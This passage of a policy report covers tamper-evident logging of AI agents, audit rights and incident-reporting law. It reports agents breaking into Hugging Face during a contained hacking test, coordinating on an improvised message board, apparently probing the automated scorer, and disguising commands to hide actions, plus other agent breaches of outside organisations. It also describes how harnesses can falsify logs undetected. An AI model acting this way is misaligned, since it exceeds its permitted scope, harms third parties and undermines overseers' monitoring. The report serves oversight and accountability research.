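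Zhao also proves that no stronger signature could help. An agent that sent three approved emails in a month could have the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. A method that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't reliably show that a person approved everything. Disproving the firm's claim is easier, because a single unapproved email is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

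Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same point on working software. A harness is the program that carries out a model's tool calls, and it usually also writes the log. The researchers made one harness falsify its log during 28 runs, omitting a model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check, because the harness falsified them before it calculated any fingerprint.

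Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. A widely used coding harness, run as released, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues checked 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record outside the harness's control.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, one AI examiner detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

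An agent's own summary is no substitute for a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that in 5,115 sessions, the agents' reports mentioned on average 9.4% of the agents' actions. Summaries are supposed to be short, so this isn't evidence of concealment, but an investigator who relied on a summary would miss most of what happened.

### Finding the gaps

Sequence numbers expose some omissions. If a log contains entries 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 was removed or never stored. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate numbering for each channel, such as model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, so that a gap also shows what type of action is missing. But if the harness drops an action before numbering it, the next action gets the number it would have had, and no gap appears. The numbers should therefore come from a component that the agent and its harness don't control.

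A count kept by another company is better evidence. If the bank's log shows 1,201 model calls for one day and the provider counted 1,204, at least three calls are missing from the bank's log. The investigator should match individual request identifiers as well as totals, because omitting one call and inventing another would leave the total unchanged. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes checking AI bills by having the provider sign a receipt for every call, and those receipts could also serve as a count.

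Dai and colleagues had a separate program record all traffic between harness and model, along with the processes and file changes on the machine. They compared this second log with the harness's log in both directions. On 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in the untouched logs. The tasks were small and limited to seven minutes each, so the method may do worse on agents that work for days.

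The company that runs the second log could falsify it too. To test for that, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from those runs, and every copy matched the log. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider would have no copies. A fingerprint of each exchange could probably serve the same purpose, although it would show only that a call was missing or different, not what the call contained.

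### Actions outside the logged channel

The provider can count only the requests that reach it. If an agent sets up a nightly job that emails customers without calling the model again, the provider's and the client's records of model calls can match even though both omit the emails.

The provider's record can also contain false information from the client's machine. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the log received them, so the record of model traffic also contained the false results. The operating system's record of how each test ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

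A client can reduce the number of unlogged routes. Dai and colleagues ran agents on a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no attempt to connect any other way succeeded. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a designated action can't take effect until its log entry exists. A mail gateway could apply this rule by refusing to send any email from the agent that isn't in the log. A fault in the log would then stop the agent's work, so a client might apply the rule to payments and deletions but not to every file the agent opens.

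These measures cover only the routes that someone thought of. If an employee runs another model on a private laptop, the bank's logs will have no gap that reveals it.

### What the protections cost

Chains and trees are cheap, judging by the prototypes. The measurements below cover different work on different machines, so they give only a rough idea of scale:

| Prototype | What it does | Measured overhead |
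|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Chains each action and seals a tree every 100 actions | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, including ordinary logging |
| *Agent-Native Telemetry* | Signs records in batches of 256 | 0.266 microseconds and 0.672 bytes per record |
| *VCT* | User and server jointly sign a root covering all of an account's conversations | Up to a few milliseconds per operation; 0.9% more storage for 21 KB of text |
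| *Hearsay* | Keeps a second log outside the harness | Second log 1.08 times the size of the first, or 2.78 times as actually stored |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' logging method adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per action to a plain log, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test. The figures they present as additions are totals that include the plain log. Most of the extra bytes come from recording more detail about each action. A model call often takes seconds, so nobody would notice the delay. Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the paper's assumed prices.

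*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) reports much lower figures, partly because one signature covers 256 records. The reported time includes only preparing and signing the records. The full service that receives and stores them handles 284,000 records a second on each processor core, or about 3.5 microseconds per record. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for chat services, where a single chain would not be enough because users delete conversations and regenerate answers.

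Protecting logs against omission takes more storage than protecting them against alteration, because the second log in *Hearsay* duplicates the content of the first. The client also has to protect this second copy of sensitive text and eventually delete it.

Many of these prototypes combine existing methods. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session. It uses a signature format from software supply chains and adds a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log for each customer. IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes a general service that registers signed statements and returns receipts. It covers only software supply chains, although the design could serve other fields. Mih's proposal would use that service for agent logs, but the proposal is one person's draft and expires in March 2027 unless he renews it. A client that wants these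 protections now would have to assemble them itself.

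## Agreeing who may audit whom

A tamper-evident log helps only someone entitled to check it. An audit right is a contractual or legal entitlement to inspect another party's logs, systems or controls. European law already gives some clients and authorities such rights, but several of these rights cover only records that the inspected company holds. The newer American laws and pledges concern companies that develop models and barely cover what happens at their clients.

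| Who audits whom | What the auditor may inspect | What triggers the audit | Who pays | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client audits provider or cloud host | Controls over the client's data and records of who opened it | The client's request, as the contract allows | Whoever the contract names, often the client | Breach of contract and possibly a fine |
| Provider audits client | Whatever the client has agreed to show | A term in the contract | Whoever the contract names | Usually loss of access to the model |
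| Regulator audits either | Documents and logs that the company controls | A reasoned request or an investigation | The authority, sometimes through fees; the company bears its own costs | Fines, and at worst an order to withdraw the product |
| Independent auditor examines either | Whatever a law or the company grants | A yearly duty or an agreement | Usually the company under examination | A penalty if a law requires the audit, otherwise bad publicity |

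### Clients auditing their suppliers

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that has another firm (the processor) process personal data on its behalf must have a contract with it. The contract must require the processor to supply the information needed to show that it complies with Article 28, and to allow audits, including on-site inspections, by the client or an auditor the client appoints. The GDPR has no rule on how often audits may take place or who pays for them. A processor that refuses an audit risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

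The audit right in Article 28 covers only personal data, so the bank with the stolen key couldn't use it to find out how a supplier handles source code. It also binds only the processor, which on Amazon Bedrock is AWS. The bank could ask AWS who had opened its stored prompts, but it would have no such right against Anthropic. A provider might also argue that it searches traffic for misuse for its own purposes, which would put those searches outside Article 28.

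EU banks have a stronger right under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance. Whether the right covers an agent depends on what the bank uses it for, so it probably covers one that changes payment software but not one that drafts the staff newsletter. It's unclear whether the right extends to Anthropic when AWS runs the model.

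Once the log is in the bank's own cloud account, the bank needs audit rights mainly for the monitoring software. The bank can check its own storage settings. But unless it can inspect the software or have someone test it, it must rely on the supplier's word for what the software reads, what each alert contains and how many attacks the software misses.

### Providers auditing their clients

Neither the GDPR nor DORA gives a provider the right to inspect its client, so a provider has to obtain that right by contract. Providers need this right more than they used to, because a client that holds the log can delete part of it or leave the alerts unread.

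The provider can check most of this without reading any prompts, using the request counts and witnessed checkpoints described earlier. If the client shares the status of its alerts, the provider can also see how long they have stayed open.

An appeal is harder to settle. Suppose OpenAI restricts the bank's access because of an alert, and the bank replies that the flagged prompts were a routine security test. Somebody has to read the prompts to check, but the bank may have a legal duty not to show them to OpenAI. The two companies could name a law firm or security company in advance to read the prompts and report only whether they support the alert.

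Software licences offer a precedent for dividing the cost, since the supplier usually pays to audit its customer unless it finds a serious breach. They are a less reassuring precedent for what happens when a client refuses an audit, because an AI provider can stop answering requests immediately. In a dispute over price, a provider could demand an inspection at short notice and cut the bank off when it objected. The contract therefore has to grant the right to audit and also limit what the provider can do if the client refuses. Some clients will refuse any such term. The Pentagon, for example, held it against Anthropic that the company had asked even one question about an operation.

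### What authorities can demand

Article 21 of the AI Act lets an authority send the provider of a high-risk system a reasoned request for documents showing that the system complies. The provider must also give access to the system's automatic logs, but again only the logs under its control. The article and the retention duties described earlier will apply to hiring systems from December 2027.

If a retailer's hiring agent writes its log to the retailer's own cloud account, an authority that asks the software firm for the log will get technical documents and a referral. It then has to ask the retailer, which must cooperate under Article 26 of the AI Act. EU market-surveillance law, which the Act extends to clients, also lets authorities demand documents and inspect business premises. Asking one company at a time could take weeks while the log approaches its deletion date, so the authority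 would do better to write to both on the same day.

DORA also lets European supervisors designate a technology supplier to banks as critical, inspect it directly and charge it for the oversight. Their first list, in November 2025, included the largest hosts (AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft) but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A critical supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

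The European Commission has had separate powers since August 2, 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. For that evaluation, it can request API access or the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

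These powers don't cover a log that only the client holds, because Articles 91 and 92 are directed at the model's provider. If the Commission needed traffic to assess compliance, it could plausibly ask Anthropic for any that Anthropic stores for 30 days. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic would have at most the alerts. The Commission may therefore lose a source of evidence about how people misuse models if clients hold the logs, but it would still be able to test the models themselves.

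### Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. The audit requirement in SB 315 applies to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Cooley, 2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

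Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden writes that it covers the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe it as limited to the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes among these risks those from the developer's internal use of its own models. On the narrower reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its framework, and would examine the developer's monitoring of clients only as far as the framework covers it.

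The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can't provide logs it doesn't have, and the audit duty doesn't extend to its clients. For example, a bank with $20 billion in revenue doesn't need an audit under SB 315 if it has never trained a frontier model.

California has regulated the auditors instead. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can verify that AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Registered auditors may not prevent employees from whistleblowing or punish them for it. According to CalMatters, the consequences of a violation include removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general.

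AB 1405 could cover audits of a developer's model or of a client's system. An early version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), set minimum standards for AI audits that other state statutes call for. An auditor registry of this kind doesn't itself entitle anyone to see a log, so the auditor still needs a contract or another law that grants access.

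### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Anthropic has gone further so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can therefore examine how Anthropic builds and guards its systems, but not what clients do with them.

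OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. It says the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", so they don't cover use at clients. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people worked at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests.

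Several researchers think this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to staff. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Illinois auditors will have to check roughly this from 2028.

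The White House accord of September 29 is broader but weaker. Six companies agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work, and to have a board committee receive the results. The controls apply to models "during training and deployment", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could reasonably read "deployment" to include a provider's monitoring of its clients, but the accord doesn't give auditors access to the clients' own logs. It creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Amazon and Microsoft, which run other companies' models for many clients, did not sign it.

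### Outside auditors and deployment data

So the new audits mostly leave out what models do when clients use them. That is a serious gap, because tests are a poor guide to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the settings it covers. Logs record what models did outside those settings.

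*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing. Under it, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and measure their practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, which the paper recommends soon for the leading developers, auditors see more and look at the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

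They deliberately leave out companies that only use or integrate other firms' models, reasoning that developers control a model's basic capabilities and that an audit of a client is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. They accept that high-risk settings also need their own assessments. For the bank, an audit of this kind could establish that EFS works as Anthropic describes, but not that the bank had switched it on in every region or that anyone was reading the alerts.

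One of their ideas suits monitoring software particularly well. An audit report should state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. If an auditor measures how many attacks EFS detects in March and Anthropic replaces the classifier in April, the bank should stop relying on the March figure.

Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 real conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code. The researchers never received raw transcripts, and the pilot left out business and API customers.

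The size of such a sample matters because serious misuse is rare. In the earlier invented example, 10 sessions in a million were harmful. The chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

That is about 1% for an auditor who reads 1,000 sessions and about 92% for a sample of 250,000. No team of people could read 250,000 sessions, so software would have to search them. An auditor who wants to know whether monitoring works would learn more from staged attacks, such as those a client's own security team could run.

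A similar arrangement might work for client-held logs. An industry body could send 20 banks the same question, such as how many serious alerts stayed open for more than two days, and each bank's software could return only a number, so no prompts would leave the bank. Somebody would still have to check that the banks ran the query honestly, for example by inspecting two at random.

### Secrecy, cost and captured auditors

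Companies object that auditors might leak what they see. To reduce this risk, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who inside the organisation knows what. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. These answers work better for a developer's own secrets than for a client's log, which contains information about people who did not agree to share it with auditors. Anthropic was probably right to keep customer data from METR, at least until there is a way to query the data without reading it.

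Trade secrets cause a different problem, because the same fact may be commercially valuable and relevant to risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this has led to disputes and redactions. The best solution is to separate what an auditor may see from what it may publish, as SB 315 does. The auditor gets unredacted material. The public gets a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic can make METR redact narrowly defined information, but METR may publicly question the redaction. Apollo has agreed to withhold what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a finding that only employees know about, although Apollo may disclose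 that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The burden on providers is a weaker objection to audits if clients share them. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business clients and each sends inspectors for two days a year. Over 250 working days, the provider would host inspectors from an average of 80 clients a day. If the clients formed groups of 50, it would host fewer than two groups a day on average. DORA's detailed rules allow banks to pool audits. They also let a bank start from its provider's certificates, but over time it may not rely on certificates alone for critical functions.

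The fear that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them is harder to answer. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on one model before publication. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings, but its evaluators with the least access still need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. Accenture, the first evaluator it named, may be large enough to pass that test. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company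 they assess, and Accenture seems to fail that stricter test.

Illinois addresses part of this. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed SB 315, explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Until somebody else chooses or pays the auditor, a client should treat a favourable report as useful evidence but keep its own right to inspect.

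### A clause for the bank

Suppose the bank uses a Claude model through a cloud host and keeps the log in its own account under EFS. The bank needs the following points in its contract with the host, and in a matching agreement with the provider if the host can't bind the provider. The time periods are suggestions.

1. The bank may inspect the controls that protect its data, the record of every person and program that opened its log, the full list of fields in an alert, and the results of tests on the monitoring software. It may not see other clients' data or the model's weights.
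2. The provider and the host may check that the log is complete, using request counts, identifiers and checkpoints, and may see whether the bank has dealt with its alerts. They may not read prompts or answers without the bank's written consent.
3. If the parties disagree about a flagged conversation, a reader whom they have already named will examine it and report only whether it supports the alert.
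4. Either side may request one audit a year with 30 days' notice. It may request another with 24 hours' notice if records are missing, a credential appears to be stolen or a serious alert has gone unanswered for two days.
5. An auditor must disclose its business with every party. It may not have other significant business with the company it examines. The bank may join an audit with other clients.
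6. Whoever asks for an audit pays for it, unless it finds a serious breach. The party in breach then pays.
7. Once anyone gives notice of an audit, every party stops deleting the records it concerns.
8. The audited company has ten days to correct factual errors. It may remove trade secrets from a public version, but not from the version for the other party's board. The report must list what the auditor asked for and didn't get.
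9. Nothing in this clause limits or delays a regulator. A party that receives a regulator's request for these logs tells the others, unless the law forbids it.
10. If the host or the provider refuses an audit, the bank may leave without penalty and take its records with it. If the bank refuses, the provider may suspend only its most capable models, after 48 hours' notice, or at once if it has evidence of a continuing attack.
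11. A named expert decides within five days whether a request is within these terms. The rights last for a year after the contract ends.

A large European bank can probably obtain the first and ninth points, because DORA requires it to have something similar for its critical functions. The third and eleventh are harder to obtain because they let an outsider overrule a provider on safety. A 30-person software company is unlikely to get any of these points on its own. Its best chance is to ask for the host's existing audit reports and join a shared audit if one exists.

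## Investigating and reporting incidents when the evidence is divided

Unlike audits, incidents come without warning, and by the time somebody notices one, part of the log may be a few days from deletion. Investigators have to save the evidence, collect it from several companies and work out which authority to tell, often before they know what happened.

### The order of work after an alert

Suppose the bank gets an alert that someone may be using a stolen key. Its staff should work in roughly this order:

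1. Preserve the records. The staff list every log that might matter and when it expires, switch off automatic deletion in the bank's own storage, and ask the provider and the host in writing to do the same.
2. Stop the harm, usually by cancelling the key or ending the agent's process.
3. Join the bank's records to those of the provider, the host and any victim.
4. Establish what the system did, and list what nobody can establish.
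5. Compare the result with the threshold in each law that applies.
6. Notify whoever the law or the contract requires, and send corrections later.

Preserving the logs comes first because they expire. If a log is kept for 30 days, each day of delay can erase the oldest day of text, which may be the day the thief revealed what he wanted. Cancelling the key is also urgent, so a second person should do it at the same time. Some legal deadlines are as short as 24 hours, so the bank may have to notify an authority while it is still combining the records.

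*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information that help explain an incident: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. The client usually has the tool details and perhaps the log, but if the model is rented, only the provider or host can keep the exact version available. Without that version, an investigator can't rerun the cleanup task to see whether the agent would delete the backups again.

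Once the EU's reporting rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 73* will require the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For example, the software firm that sells the hiring agent couldn't swap the model to see whether the fault went away without first informing the authorities.

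Investigators should also state which logs they read. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't mean nothing left the system.

### What stored logs made possible in 2026

Investigations of three incidents in 2026 depended on records. The incidents involved the AI companies' own agents, not systems at clients, so the companies already held much of the evidence. Someone investigating an incident at a client would usually start with less evidence.

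In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills in which OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw that agents were reaching the internet and that one was using an improvised message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, responders found that an internal software server had been compromised at administrator level, took it offline and preserved its storage. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

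OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had the records, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

OpenAI recognised the attack as its own only after exchanging information with the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

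The stored text then let outsiders study the agents' motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices with over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts suggested that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face's server logs could hardly have shown which motive the agents had.

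Even this collection had gaps. After the investigators complained about missing data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a joint project, was an agent's name. The fuller set still lacked a small part of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions on a small scale, for example by making one command look like another. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A client with a large log would face the same problems.

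OpenAI's own response to the incident was outside the investigators' scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Logs from April that were deleted after 30 days would have been gone by May 30. A review in July could therefore have found the earliest breaches only in records kept for longer.

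Providers commonly store clients' prompts for 30 days, which would also have been too short for investigating an incident that OpenAI reported on September 10. Its agents had gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and OpenAI learned of this in August. A 30-day log of June 18 would have been deleted on July 18, at least two weeks before OpenAI learned of the access.

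According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. If an incident happens at a client that holds the text, the researchers would also need that client's permission.

### Who must report, and to whom

The table covers the main AI-specific reporting rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, regulates companies that train frontier models.

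| Rule | Who must tell whom | Threshold | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Client tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Immediately after identifying it | December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider tells the authority of the country where the incident occurred | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | None in the article itself; probably the dates above |
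| EU code of practice, Measure 9.3 | Provider that signed it tells the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious incident that the provider's model led to, directly or indirectly | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Published in July 2025; applies to signatories |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
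| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2027 |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

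The American threshold is much higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) both define a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes either, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

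Article 73's start date is uncertain. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems, so the postponement arguably doesn't cover it. It would be odd, though, to require reports about high-risk systems before the rest of the high-risk rules apply. A provider that already sells such a system should get legal advice before it relies on the later dates.

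Clients may have to act before anyone suffers harm. Article 26(5) applies when a client has reason to think that a high-risk system, even when used as instructed, may endanger people's health, safety or rights. The client must then suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The retailer whose hiring agent rejects everyone from one town couldn't wait for its monthly statistics to confirm the pattern. Such reports also give providers information for the monitoring that Article 72 requires of them.

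If the client can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the client instead. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. If the reporting deadline were two days, half of it would pass before the client knew it had to write the report.

None of the rules in the table clearly requires the bank to report its stolen key. Its coding agent probably isn't high-risk, the American laws bind only companies that train frontier models, and the European code binds only the provider. Older laws matter more to the bank. The GDPR gives it 72 hours to notify the privacy authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. DORA normally requires it to notify its financial supervisor within 24 hours of becoming aware of a major technology incident.

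Sector rules can also replace part of Article 73. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting duties would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights. If the bank had built its own credit-scoring agent, it could therefore have to report discrimination against applicants to one authority and an outage to another.

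A bank can still report voluntarily. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. New York's office must offer something similar. A developer that breaks California's law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

### When the clock starts

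Companies can dispute when the reporting deadlines begin. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours also start once a developer learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

The Hugging Face attack gives an idea of how much the starting point matters. OpenAI found the compromised server on July 5 and linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20. If each rule had applied, the reports would have been due on these dates:

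| Rule | Counting from July 5 | Counting from July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | July 8 | July 23 |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | July 10 | July 25 |
| California, 15 days | July 20 | August 4 |

With the earlier start, the New York and EU reports would have been due before the agents compromised Hugging Face on July 11. But none of these rules clearly applied. New York's law wasn't in force. The attack killed nobody, and it is debatable whether the agents' disguised commands met California's test for deception. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

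It is harder to determine when the reporting period starts if the client holds the text and the provider has only an alert, such as "cyber misuse, high". An alert alone usually shouldn't start the period, because most of these thresholds depend on harm and an alert is evidence only of a suspicious conversation. If every alert counted, the large client in the earlier staffing example would generate about a thousand reports a month, nearly all of them false.

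However, a provider can know of an incident without being able to read the logs. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also applies its deadlines when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Suppose a logistics company tells the provider about a break-in, and the attacker's network address matches one in an alert from the bank. The provider would then probably have enough evidence to report the incident, even if it had never seen a prompt.

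Under the code, a provider also has little excuse for not reporting an incident because the client has the evidence. The provider must report what it knows and state which information is missing. Article 73 likewise allows an incomplete first report. The code also requires the provider to look for incidents in outside sources, such as the media and incident databases, and to help clients and others report incidents to it.

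The provider will eventually need the text. Under the code, it must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. That report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. A provider that never held those inputs has to ask the client for them. The client should settle the terms before it agrees to share them, because the provider must document the relevant information it gathers and keep that documentation for at least five years.

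Article 73's deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On a literal reading, the provider's deadline could start when the client learns of it. If the retailer took ten days to mention that its hiring agent had discriminated against applicants, the software firm would have only five days left. The phrase more plausibly refers to a client that has to report in the provider's place, but the firm shouldn't count on that reading. A contract could protect the firm by requiring the retailer to call within 24 hours of learning of an incident.

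One objection to all these rules is that they reward ignorance, since a provider that can't see how its systems are used won't learn of incidents it would have to report. The EU limits this by requiring providers to monitor their systems and models after release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much of their clients' use they must be able to see.

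### The bank's stolen key, day by day

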